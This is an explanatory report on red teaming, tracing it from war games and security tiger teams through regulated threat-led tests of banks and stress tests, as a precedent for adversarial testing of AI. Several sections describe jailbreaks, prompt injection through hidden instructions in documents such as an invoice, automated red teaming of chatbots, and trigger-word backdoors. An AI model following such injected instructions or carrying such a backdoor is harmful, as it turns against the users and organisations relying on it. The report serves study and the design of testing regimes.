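# Red teaming in cybersecurity and finance as a precedent for adversarial testing of AI

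## What red teaming is and how it reached AI

Red teaming is the practice of authorising people to attack an organisation or system as an adversary would, so that its defenders can learn from the attack before a real one comes. Armed forces, intelligence agencies, software companies and banks all use it. Since about 2022, developers of AI chatbots have used the name for tests in which people, or other AI models, try to draw harmful output from a model, and in 2023 the US government wrote such tests into policy. The developers took the name from computer security, where it had a fairly exact meaning, but it lost much of that meaning when they applied it to AI.

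### A red team and its neighbours

The *red team* entry in the computer security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team as a group with permission to imitate what a potential adversary could do to an organisation's security. According to the entry, the team's job is to show both what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. People tend to forget the second purpose, which makes an exercise useful even when the defenders catch the red team early.

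Those defenders are the blue team, the staff who guard the systems day to day, often without knowing that a test is under way. NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* entry also includes a neutral white team, which referees. Before the test, the parties agree on rules of engagement, which set its scope and limits, the testers' legal protection and how they will report. The red team also needs a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they could access.

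The testers look for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software or in an organisation that let someone break its security policy. Red teaming is one way of finding them, and usually an expensive one. A mid-sized bank with a website, a payments system and two thousand staff, for example, might try several methods in turn.

The bank might start with a vulnerability scan. A program checks the machines on its network, identifies the operating system and applications each one runs, and compares them with a database of known vulnerabilities. According to NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, such scans help identify outdated software, missing patches and misconfigured machines. A scan might show that one of the bank's web servers runs an old program with a known vulnerability, but not whether anyone could use it to get in. The scanner also won't report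 vulnerabilities that nobody has catalogued.

To find out, the bank hires penetration testers, who search a named system for weaknesses they can exploit. NIST (2008), in a bulletin about the same guide, distinguishes scanning, which looks for potential vulnerabilities, from penetration testing, which confirms that they exist. The bank gives the testers two weeks on its online banking site and tells its IT staff about the test. The testers exploit the hole in the web server, read a customer's account balance, and report it. The payments system is outside the agreed scope, so the test does not show whether they could have reached it.

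The bank could also open a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for the vulnerabilities they report. It would have little control over who looks or how hard they try, and would pay only for results. For example, a student on another continent might report that the password-reset page reveals which email addresses belong to customers, and receive a few hundred pounds.

A red team starts with a goal, such as showing that a thief could send a fraudulent payment, rather than a system to test. It spends some weeks reading what the bank's employees post about their jobs, sends one of them a convincing email, takes over a laptop and works its way towards the payments system. It may never use the faulty web server. The blue team has had no warning, so the exercise tests them too. If an alarm went off and an overworked analyst closed the ticket, that is probably the exercise's most valuable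 finding, and the scan, the penetration test and the bounty would all have missed it.

### From war games to banks

Accounts of red teaming's origin differ. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian war game of 1812 in which blue pieces stood for Prussia's own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American Cold War simulations in the 1960s. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The two accounts are compatible if the colours came from Prussia and the practice, under its English name, began in the United States.

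Even then, red teaming was used for more than simulated battles. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, assigned a red team and a blue team to explore which contractor should build an experimental aircraft. Another exercise modelled the negotiation of an arms control treaty. So from early on, a red team could argue against a plan as well as attack a target. The later dispute over the term's use in AI goes back to these two uses.

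Attack teams moved into computing with time-sharing, which in the 1960s let many users work on one machine over communication lines and created the risk that one user could reach another's files. In the 1970s the US government and industry sponsored "tiger teams" to break into such systems and report the holes, and the teams got into nearly every system they tried. The term "tiger team" came from aerospace, where a 1964 paper used it for specialists who hunt down every possible source of failure in a spacecraft. Majumdar and colleagues date the security tiger teams to the 1990s, about two decades too late. The US Air Force also evaluated the Multics operating system in 1974. James P. Anderson, whose company the Air Force had hired in the early 1970s, described an attack as a sequence that penetration testers still roughly follow: finding an exploitable vulnerability, designing and testing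 an attack around it, and carrying information out.

According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency set up red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems, and in 1997 one of its teams attacked the Defense Department's networks in an exercise called Eligible Receiver. The use of red teams to argue against accepted views grew after intelligence failures. Israel created a unit to argue the opposite of the prevailing view after the surprise attack of 1973. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA formed a "Red Cell", and the US Army later opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to question the assumptions in a plan. A red teaming glossary from the University at Albany (2019) includes terms from both practices, listing penetration testing alongside the devil's advocate and "mirror-imaging", the mistake of assuming that an adversary thinks as the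 analyst does.

Financial regulators began using red teaming in 2014, when the Bank of England introduced its CBEST scheme. The European Central Bank followed with TIBER-EU in 2018. Under these schemes, large banks undergo "threat-led tests", which are red team exercises on a bank's live systems, based on intelligence about real attackers and overseen by a regulator.

### What testers attack in an AI system

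The AI systems relevant here are generative models, which are trained systems that produce text, images or actions by sampling. A generative chatbot computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given the text so far, then picks one at random according to those odds, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers, whereas a login page seldom responds differently to the same input. A tester who gets a refusal on the first try may get the harmful answer on the tenth.

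Developers add safeguards meant to stop a model from giving harmful output. They may train the model to refuse, or add filters that check its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model do what the safeguards should prevent, and the attacker is the user who types it. In prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, who hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document. The AI system reads that material for an honest user and follows the hidden instructions. This works because a language model receives the user's request and the document as one sequence of text, and can't reliably tell instructions from content.

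At the imaginary bank, a customer who talks the chatbot into explaining how to launder money has found a jailbreak. If a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, and the assistant that reads the accounts department's post follows them, that is prompt injection. The harm is limited if the assistant can only write summaries, but it could be much greater if the assistant is an agent, a generative model connected to tools that let it send emails, run code or make payments.

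A "flaw" is any unwanted behaviour that testers find in an AI system, whether or not it breaks a security policy. The term is wider than "vulnerability", which fits poorly when a chatbot insults a customer or invents an interest rate, since these cases involve neither a breach of security policy nor an intruder. Testers often measure flaws by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour.

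### The first AI red teams

An early proposal to apply red teaming to AI came in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by researchers in AI, security and policy that grew out of a workshop. They recommended adopting good practice from fields with more experience of technology that can be used for good or harm, especially computer security, and gave "extensive use" of red teaming as an example that the workshop's participants thought clearly valuable. They described red teaming as it is done in security, where experts or members of an organisation plan and carry out attacks on the organisation's "systems and practices", with some limits to prevent lasting damage. For AI, however, they asked developers to look for "potential security vulnerabilities and safety issues", which already extended the term beyond security.

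Companies modelled AI red teaming on security red teaming. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) describes AI red teams as professionals who look at a system from an adversary's point of view, and says most of them work in large industry and government labs. It also suggests that an independent third party could do the work. By 2023 Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had all published accounts of their approach, nearly all of which would have been familiar to a security professional. Google's covered backdoors, in which someone tampers with a model so that it behaves differently when its input contains a trigger word, and attempts to copy an entire model. NVIDIA's covered the whole process of building an AI system and included tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an imagined failure.

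Two papers from 2022 did something different, and the current sense of the term owes much to them.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) begins with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that hostile users provoked into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed that one. The team at DeepMind reasoned that people writing test questions by hand would always leave such gaps, so they had one language model write the questions, and a classifier judge whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Half a million questions, generated without any examples to learn from, drew offensive replies 3.7 percent of the time, for a total of 18,444 failures. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for each success, which raised the rate above 40 percent,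 but 78 percent of the questions now contained the same word. A milder version of the training produced questions about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries. The attack success rate alone can therefore mislead, because it can rise while the questions become less varied.

This experiment also shows why the phrase "AI red teaming" confuses people. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) notes that it can mean attacking AI systems or using AI to attack any technical system. Perez and colleagues did both. In the rest of this report, the phrase means testing AI.

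For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack a language model. Most came through an online marketplace for small tasks, which paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The researchers asked them to "make the AI behave badly" in any way they chose. At every turn, a worker saw two replies from the model and picked the more harmful one. The replies were randomly sampled, so showing two doubled the chance of catching a bad one. The researchers also used the workers' choices as training data for a safer model. At the end of each conversation, the worker scored the attack from 0 to 4.

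The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, each in four versions, and rated about 35 percent of their own attacks as successful. Among models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give replies that human judges prefer, larger ones were harder to attack according to an automatic score of harmfulness, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The version that was hardest to attack drafted sixteen replies and gave only the least harmful, though it often resisted attacks by being evasive.

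Like a security red team, the crowdworkers were authorised and hostile, but they imitated no particular adversary, faced no blue team and attacked a model with no organisation around it. About 50 of them produced some 80 percent of the attacks, and a few filled their quota by using one template repeatedly, which the pay scheme encouraged. Nobody tried to get harmful code out of the models, although they had been trained partly on computer code. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. When three reviewers re-scored a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with the original attackers was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.49 when they only had to choose between success and failure. Success is easier to judge in the imaginary bank exercise, because the payment either went out or did not.

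Ganguli and colleagues recognized much of this, and listed "what constitutes a successful red team attempt" among the field's unsettled questions. They defined red teaming as a way to "adversarially probe a language model for harmful outputs" and then update the model to avoid them. This definition kept the repair step from earlier red teaming, but the target was now a model and the findings were its outputs.

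### The term in law

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October, defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often with the developers' help and under controlled conditions. Dedicated red teams using adversarial methods "most often" do the work, so the definition does not strictly require an adversarial team. The order's examples of what testers might find include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen undesirable behaviour, and the system's limitations.

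This definition is much broader than NIST's older one. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed at the time that the order used "red teaming" as an umbrella term for many kinds of test, arguably including penetration tests, automated scans and bug bounties. They thought it risky to blur methods that work differently, and they warned against emphasizing red teaming at the expense of other safeguards. The wording mattered because the order directed NIST to write guidelines for such tests and required the developers of the most powerful models to report their results to the government.

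President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), but its definition is still in use. Majumdar and colleagues (2025) follow it almost phrase by phrase in their working definition. In June 2026 Trump signed a new order that sets up voluntary testing of new models and disclaims any mandatory licence. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces the change in policy to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model whose ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities alarmed officials.

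### The quarrel over prompting

As the legal definition of red teaming widened, the practice narrowed. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, where thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models with typed prompts. Soon afterwards, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) objected in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (2023) that red teaming was becoming a name for prompting. They argued that coaxing a chatbot into a bad answer is closer to checking how software behaves at its limits than to emulating an attack. Prompting also leaves out AI systems that do not take language as input. It favours safety, meaning less harm from misuse or malfunction, over security, meaning defence against malicious actors, who might prefer to steal the model or poison the data it learns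 from. The researchers worried that if regulators require "red teaming" without an agreed definition, a company can comply by doing almost anything.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking about plans, and that AI companies have reduced it to hunting for flaws in a model they have already built. They want red teams at every stage of a system's life, from the first idea to its retirement, with model testing as only one part of the work. At the bank, such a team would have asked whether an assistant should be reading invoices at all, whereas prompt testers who arrive after the launch can only check whether someone can fool it.

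Geiger and Chopra find the official term too broad, while CSET and Majumdar et al. find the practice too narrow. Both criticisms seem right, because the term now covers many flaws beyond security, while testers now usually attack a model through prompts rather than an organisation through a wider range of means.

Majumdar and colleagues' historical argument is weaker than the rest of their case. Tiger teams and the NSA's red teams also attacked finished systems, so the practice is not a recent departure from the original idea. Prompting looks much more like a loss when compared with what security red teams were doing by 2022. They imitated a particular attacker, pursued a goal in a live organisation, and found out whether anyone noticed. A tester who prompts a chatbot in a controlled environment usually does none of this.

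*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) proposes making AI red teaming a specialised branch of cybersecurity red teaming. AI teams would gain a tested way of emulating realistic adversaries and formal rules of engagement that hold both sides to account. Cybersecurity teams would also need to learn new skills, because AI systems fail in unfamiliar ways and often contain bugs that nobody can patch, which changes what a team should do with its findings.

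## How regulators test live banks with simulated attacks

Large European banks already work under formal rules like those Sinha and colleagues want for AI testers. A regulator follows the banks' threat-led tests from the first plans to the repairs.

### From a British scheme to an EU law

The Bank of England developed its 2014 scheme, CBEST, with the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and CREST, a membership body for security companies. According to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework*, no central bank had led a scheme of this type before. The European Central Bank's 2018 framework, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), was meant to provide one common method, because a bank with branches in five countries might otherwise face five incompatible tests. Countries could choose whether to adopt it.

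The EU made such tests compulsory with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), adopted in December 2022 and applied since 17 January 2025. Designated firms must undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, although the authority in charge can change the interval. DORA and the rules made under it set out what a test must achieve. TIBER-EU, which the ECB revised in January 2025, explains how to run one but has no legal force of its own, according to the *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, the ECB's guide for the large banks it supervises directly.

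*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. They cover banks whose failure would endanger the global or a national financial system, the central institutions that clear trades and hold securities, and the biggest payment companies, trading venues and insurers. A payment company qualifies, for example, if it handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can excuse a firm if its importance or its risks do not justify a test. The Commission wanted to test only firms that warrant it, because the tests are complicated and can do damage.

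### Choosing the targets in secret

Lindholt, an invented bank, is large enough for the ECB to supervise directly. In early February its deputy chief risk officer receives a letter announcing a test. The ECB has appointed a test manager and an alternate, who will approve the main documents and check that the bank follows the rules. The bank runs the test itself and remains responsible for whatever goes wrong.

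The deputy chief risk officer picks four colleagues to form the control team, the small group that manages the test. Within the bank, only the control team and the board may know about it. The team's members must be senior enough to stop the attack, and serious security alerts must eventually reach at least one of them. The blue team includes staff at the bank's outside IT suppliers, who must not know either. The control team refers to the test only as "Teapot", because a stray email about a test of Lindholt Bank could reveal it to the blue team or, worse, to a criminal.

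The European Commission explains in the regulation that the test is kept secret because security staff who knew about it would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result. The bank would then learn how well its defenders perform when they expect an attack, although they seldom expect real ones.

The control team next decides what the red team should attack. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), it starts with the bank's "critical or important functions", meaning those whose failure would seriously harm its finances, interrupt its services or put it in breach of its licence. The ECB considers ten functions a sensible maximum, and a bank that leaves one out must explain why. Lindholt chooses payments, customer accounts and mobile banking. It then lists the computer systems behind each function and sets at least one "flag" for every system. A flag is an objective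 for the red team, and reaching it proves that a real attacker could have done serious harm.

Lindholt's flags include the following:

- For payments, the red team must change the destination account in a dummy payment order.
- For customer accounts, it must copy a set of made-up customer records out of the database.
- For mobile banking, it must gain enough control of the servers to switch the service off, and stop there.

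The board must approve the scope and the test manager must check it within six months of the letter. The bank has to submit an outline plan after three months.

The UK gives the regulator more control at this stage. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulator names the business services that the test will cover, and the bank proposes the systems that support them. This makes it harder for a bank to keep a weak service out of the test.

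### Studying the attackers

Lindholt hires an outside threat intelligence provider and an outside red team. One company can supply both, but the two teams must then work separately. The rules do not give a reason, but presumably a red team that wrote its own intelligence would be tempted to conclude that the bank's most likely attackers use the methods the team is good at.

The intelligence provider spends four to six weeks researching the bank and its possible attackers. It looks at the bank as an attacker would, searching for leaked staff passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, outdated software visible from the internet, and revealing posts by employees. It also studies who might attack a bank like Lindholt, what they want and how they usually work. Real attackers can spend months on such research and break the law while doing it, so the bank gives the provider some information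 that the provider could not legally obtain in that time, such as an overview of each system in scope. The ECB limits this help to facts that an advanced attacker could have discovered eventually.

The provider then proposes a range of scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three. Together, these must cover attacks on availability, which stop a service from working; attacks on integrity, which corrupt data; and attacks on confidentiality, which expose secrets. Without this requirement, a bank could test three ways of stealing customer records without testing whether someone could tamper with its payments.

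Lindholt bases its availability scenario on a criminal gang that shuts down companies' systems and demands a ransom, and its integrity scenario on thieves who alter payment instructions. The provider suggests a confidentiality scenario in which an intruder joins a video call with the help desk, uses a live deepfake of an executive's face and voice, and asks for a new password. The provider has not seen anyone try this on a bank like Lindholt but expects it soon. The ECB calls this kind of scenario "scenario-X" and allows at most one per test. It may go beyond what known attackers do, but the other scenarios must be based on evidence about real attackers. The limit seems sensible, since a test made up of imaginative scenarios could miss the ordinary methods that criminals use every day.

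Over the next two or three weeks, the red team turns the scenarios into a plan that describes each expected route to a flag, alternatives in case one fails, the methods the testers may not use, and the points at which they might need help. The control team and the test manager must both approve the plan.

### Twelve weeks of attack

The attack begins at the end of September. EU rules require it to last at least twelve weeks, so that the testers have time to get in, move through the network, reach their flags and get out. They report to the control team and the test manager at least once a week.

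Lindholt's defences hold for the first three weeks. The red team sends employees convincing emails with a malicious link, but the mail filter stops most of them and staff report the rest. A penetration test might end there, with a good result for the bank. In a threat-led test, the control team gives the red team a "leg-up", which is help to continue when the testers cannot advance on their own. Lindholt provides an ordinary employee's laptop and login, as if someone had clicked the link.

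Testers get leg-ups because they have less time than criminals and must obey the law. A gang with a year to spend might get past filters that stop a red team for three weeks, and a test that ended at the filters would not show what happens behind them. The control team and the test manager approve each leg-up, and the red team lists them all in its report so that readers can tell what the testers achieved without help. The bank may not hand over a flag or switch off a security control, because either would defeat the purpose of the test. Under CBEST, this practice is called "de-chaining" because it breaks the chain of steps that an attacker would normally have to complete in order.

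The red team uses the laptop to find an old account that has far more access than it needs. In the seventh week, the team uses that account to enter the payments system and change the dummy order. It has captured its first flag, and nobody at the bank reacts.

Two weeks later, as the testers work their way towards the mobile banking servers, an analyst notices odd traffic, disconnects the laptop and recognises a tool that belongs to a well-known testing company. The bank doesn't have to abandon the test. With the test manager's agreement, the control team tells the analyst about the test and asks her to keep it secret, and the red team carries on from another machine. If the whole blue team had found out, the bank could have asked to finish the test as an open exercise, with attackers and defenders working together, but the rules allow that only as a last resort.

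In the eleventh week, the red team makes a fake video call to the help desk, posing as an executive. The help desk worker politely hangs up and calls the executive back on the number in the staff directory. By the time the test ends, just before Christmas, the red team has captured one of the three flags.

### Why the systems are live, and how the bank limits the damage

All of this happened on the systems that Lindholt's customers were using. Testing a copy would have been safer, but the bank would have learned much less, because a copy has no analyst watching it at night, no help desk to deceive, and probably no forgotten account like the one that let the testers into the payments system. The ECB wants the test to cover people and procedures as well as technology, and only the working bank has all three together. CBEST also requires live systems, unless there are legal or ethical obstacles.

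Regulators acknowledge that a tester could crash a server, corrupt data or expose customers' details, and that a failed payments system at one large bank could affect other banks. Before the attack, the control team assesses the risks, including those to the wider financial system, and checks that it can restore the systems from backups. It reviews the assessment during the test and can halt the attack at any time. The testers' contracts prohibit destroying equipment, deliberately interrupting a critical function, going outside the agreed scope, and blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees. External testers also need insurance that covers their negligence and misconduct.

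Some attacks are too destructive to carry out in full. The Bank of England's guide suggests that testers can stop once they are in a position to do the damage, as Lindholt did with its flag for mobile banking. The tested bank then has to accept that the last step remains unproven. The guide lists attacks that flood a service with traffic among those that may fall outside a CBEST test, and encourages firms to explore them separately.

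A less obvious danger comes from the defenders. When Lindholt's analyst disconnected the laptop, one of her colleagues started drafting a report to the national cyber response team and proposed taking the payments system offline. That might have been the right decision in a real attack, but during a test it would have caused the disruption everyone was trying to avoid. The European Commission lists the blue team's actions among the risks that a bank has to assess. For this reason, a member of the control team sits at the top of the incident reporting chain, where she was able to receive the proposal and quietly stop it.

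If the red team finds a hole too dangerous to leave open for the rest of the test, the bank can repair it immediately. Under CBEST, if the intelligence provider finds a hole before the attack, the bank closes it and the red team later simulates it as if it were still open, so reporting the hole does not deprive the testers of their best route. After the test, the testers remove their hidden access and any malicious software, and securely delete the passwords they collected. Their reports could help someone rob the bank, so the people involved restrict who can read them and, if the authority asks them to, remove details such as machine names before sharing the reports with it.

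### Replaying the attack and planning repairs

Once the attack is over, the control team tells the blue team about the test. The red team has four weeks to write its report, which covers the routes that worked, those that failed, every leg-up, and the causes of each success. The blue team then writes its own report, which lists what it noticed and did at each step of the attack. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two teams meet for the replay, where they go through the whole attack.

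At Lindholt's replay, the red team explains that it entered the payments system at two in the morning on a Tuesday in November. The defenders check their records and find that their monitoring software raised an alarm four minutes later but sent it to the mailbox of a team that no longer exists. Neither side could have discovered this alone, because the attackers did not know they had triggered an alarm and the defenders had no reason to search that night's records.

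The teams also hold a "purple teaming" exercise, named after the mixture of red and blue, in which they work together on questions the attack left unanswered. At Lindholt, they consider what would have happened if the help desk had issued the password, and find that the red team could have used the executive's account to open the entire customer database.

The bank then has eight weeks to summarise the test and write a repair plan, counted from the day the authority confirms that both teams' reports are complete. For each finding, the plan gives the cause, the proposed remedy, the people responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing. Lindholt redirects the alarm to the right mailbox. Because the plan has to deal with the cause, the bank also decides that someone must check where alarms go whenever it reorganises a department.

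In June, about sixteen months after the letter, the ECB issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test according to the rules. It records the dates, the functions in scope, any of those the testers did not reach, the length of the attack, and whether the bank used its own staff as testers. It does not have to include the number of flags the red team captured. Authorities in other EU countries can accept the attestation, which saves Lindholt from repeating the test for each of them.

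CBEST tests take nine to twelve months on average. Besides the simulated attack, they include formal assessments of how well the firm detects and responds to attacks and of its own threat intelligence work. Afterwards the regulator tracks the firm's fixes, often for another six to twelve months. It also publishes anonymised lessons for the whole industry, which for 2025 included frequent failures to configure systems securely, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

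### Why there is no pass or fail

It is hard to say whether Lindholt passed. The red team captured one flag out of three, but only after the bank had given it a laptop. The help desk did well, though on another day a different worker might have issued the password. Neither the ECB nor the Bank of England treats these tests as something a firm can pass or fail. The ECB calls them snapshots and wants banks to use them to learn their strengths and weaknesses.

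Leg-ups alone would make a pass mark hard to defend, because a bank with strong outer defences gives its testers more help than a bank with weak ones and may lose just as many flags. A pass mark would also encourage banks to make the test easier. Lindholt chose its functions, set its flags and paid its testers. If losing a flag meant failing, it would have had good reason to choose easy functions, set remote flags and hire mediocre testers.

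Removing the pass mark reduces the temptation to manipulate a test but does not eliminate it, since supervisors still read the results. The Bank of England requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect a firm of manipulating a test, for example by excluding vulnerable systems, warning the security staff or pressing for a favourable report. Firms must also report testers who rig the process.

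A bank can still fail to carry out a valid test. If someone warns the blue team, or the testers are incompetent, the test manager can recommend that the authority withhold the attestation. Under the ECB's guide for large banks, the ECB can also end a test and require the bank to repeat it. The bank's regular supervisors later assess the findings and the repair plan, so a poor result has consequences even without a grade. The ECB strongly encourages authorities to keep test managers out of that supervision. A bank will presumably speak more openly to a test manager who does not also supervise it.

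### Who may attack a bank

Testing a live payments system with simulated attacks is sensible only if the testers are highly skilled. The European Commission requires an external red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and two or more testers with at least two years each. The testers must supply five references from earlier work, and the team's members must together have taken part in at least five previous tests. Intelligence providers face similar requirements. The bank chooses the companies but cannot sign a contract if the authority finds them unsuitable. If no qualified company is available, the bank may hire one that does not meet the requirements, but the bank must take measures against the added risk and record them.

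The UK relies more on licensing. The Bank of England accredits the companies that may work on CBEST tests. They must belong to CREST, follow its code of conduct and employ people who have passed its examinations. A certified person signs off each major piece of work. Accreditation means banks don't have to judge the testers' competence from scratch, but they can only choose from the companies on the list.

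EU rules also limit how often banks can test themselves. Some firms may use their own employees as testers if the authority agrees, but every third test must use external testers. A mixed team counts as internal. Large banks under the ECB's direct supervision can use only external testers. Employees save time because they know the bank well, but they also know which alarms to avoid and may have stopped noticing oddities that a stranger would question. The intelligence provider must always be external. The regulation does not require a bank to change its external testers between tests, so the same company could in principle attack Lindholt every three years.

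### A lighter version for smaller firms

A full test is too much for many firms, and in 2024 the UK authorities and CREST published a guide to a lighter scheme, STAR-FS. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Implementation Guide* (2024) encourages firms to consider such a test as part of their security programme. The test follows the same sequence as CBEST, from intelligence through attack to repair plan. According to MDSec, a company that carries out such tests, the scheme extends the approach to a wider range of banks, building societies and insurers, and the firm's own control group defines the scope. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Detection & Response Assessment Guide* (2024) explains that assessing how well the firm detects and responds to attacks is optional. A firm can use STAR-FS to learn the method before a regulator asks it to undergo the full version, but it is under less outside pressure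 to choose a demanding test.

### Features that an AI regime could copy

Someone designing similar tests for AI developers could take over these features:

- An outside authority approves the scope, and the developer has to explain anything important that it leaves out.
- One group studies who is likely to attack the system and why, and a separate group carries out the attacks.
- Only a few people at the developer know about the test. The staff who watch for misuse do not.
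- The testers attack the product that customers use, with all its filters and monitoring in place, for a fixed minimum period.
- When the testers get stuck, the developer gives them something that a patient attacker could eventually have obtained, and everyone records it.
- Attackers and defenders go through the attack together afterwards.
- Each finding leads to a repair with a cause, a responsible person and a date, and the authority sees the plan.
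- The certificate confirms that the test was a proper one and does not grade the system.
- Testers need proven experience, outsiders take part at regular intervals, and both sides must report attempts to rig the result.

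## Stress tests and model validation in banking

Banks fail far more often because borrowers stop repaying or depositors panic than because someone breaks in, and supervisors test for those dangers too. In a stress test, they calculate whether a bank would survive a severe but plausible economic scenario. In model validation, experts check the formulas a bank relies on, such as the one that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Both aim, like a red team exercise, to find out how something could fail before it does, though neither simulates an attacker. Both also have well-documented weaknesses that matter for testing AI in a similar way.

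### How a stress test works

The supervisor first writes a scenario. For its 2026 test of 32 large banks, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used one in which unemployment rises to 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Statistical models then estimate each bank's loan losses in that scenario, and the supervisor compares the capital the bank would have left with a threshold. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

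Suppose that Lindholt, the invented bank from the threat-led test, has €100 billion of loans and €12 billion of capital, and that a scenario of this kind produces the following losses:

| Loans | Amount | Share lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | €60 billion | 3% | €1.8 billion |
| Commercial property | €20 billion | 15% | €3.0 billion |
| Other business loans | €20 billion | 11% | €2.2 billion |
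| Total | €100 billion | 7% | €7.0 billion |

Lindholt also earns €2 billion over the same period, so its capital falls from €12 billion to €7 billion, or 7 percent of its loans. If the threshold is 5 percent, Lindholt passes. A real test gives riskier loans more weight and follows the bank quarter by quarter. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) notes that in an early version of the Fed's annual test, a bank's main capital ratio had to stay at 5 percent or more for nine quarters. The Fed now uses the results to set each bank's "stress capital buffer", extra capital the bank must hold in normal times. A bank whose capital falls further in the test generally needs a larger buffer.

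The result depends heavily on the loss rates. If Lindholt lost four times as much on home loans as the model predicted, it would have only €1.6 billion of capital left, and the test would have given no warning.

The first big US stress test after the financial crisis, in 2009, covered the 19 largest banking groups. Most observers found it credible. Frame and colleagues think it was critical that the Treasury would provide money to a bank that fell short and could not raise it from investors. With this funding available, the supervisor could report bad results.

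### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test begins with the bank's failure and works back to the events that could cause it. British regulators began to require such tests after the 2008 crisis. Lindholt would reach its 5 percent threshold if it lost €9 billion instead of €7 billion, so its risk managers look for what could add €2 billion to its losses. Losing 25 percent on commercial property loans, rather than 15 percent, would be enough. The managers then ask what could cause such a loss, and find that most of these loans paid for offices in one city, many of them let to the same two employers. A supervisor who writes one scenario for every bank in the country would be unlikely to consider this risk.

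They may also find a cause that involves no bad loans. For example, a rumour spreads, depositors withdraw a fifth of their money in two days, and the bank has to sell its bonds at a loss to pay them.

A reverse stress test resembles a red team exercise more closely than an ordinary stress test does, because the testers choose the harm first and then search for what could cause it. However, the test does not show how likely each cause is. Any bank would fail if enough went wrong at once, so managers must decide which causes are plausible enough to act on, and they may dismiss the ones that would be expensive to fix.

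### Two tests that missed a collapse

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee American mortgages, and by mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight to supervise them and instructed it to base their capital requirements on a stress test. The office took almost a decade to develop the test. When it came into force in 2002, three prominent economists concluded that the companies' risk of insolvency would be "effectively zero" if they met the standard. Both companies met the standard comfortably for 24 quarters in a row. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

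Frame and colleagues, economists at two regional Federal Reserve banks, reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its model from mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997. It never re-estimated the model or added new variables while the rule was in force, although lenders had changed how they chose borrowers. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted. The researchers then re-estimated the model every quarter and added information such as borrowers' credit scores. The updated model would have shown a capital shortage by about mid-2007, whereas the original still showed enough capital in mid-2008.

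The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would follow the path they had taken in Texas and its neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993, which meant a fall of 11 percent from their peak, but the actual fall was 18 percent. Prices in the scenario rose for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages become more likely to default. The improved model, run with actual house prices, would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the rescue. OFHEO also counted only mortgages that the companies already had, but the loans that contributed most to their failure were made in 2007 and 2008.

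Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO simply for choosing a scenario milder than the eventual crisis, because a test harsh enough to rule out every failure might cost more than it was worth. OFHEO's failure to update its model is harder to excuse. One possible reason is that OFHEO had to publish the entire test, including every scenario, equation and parameter, which made any significant change an administrative burden.

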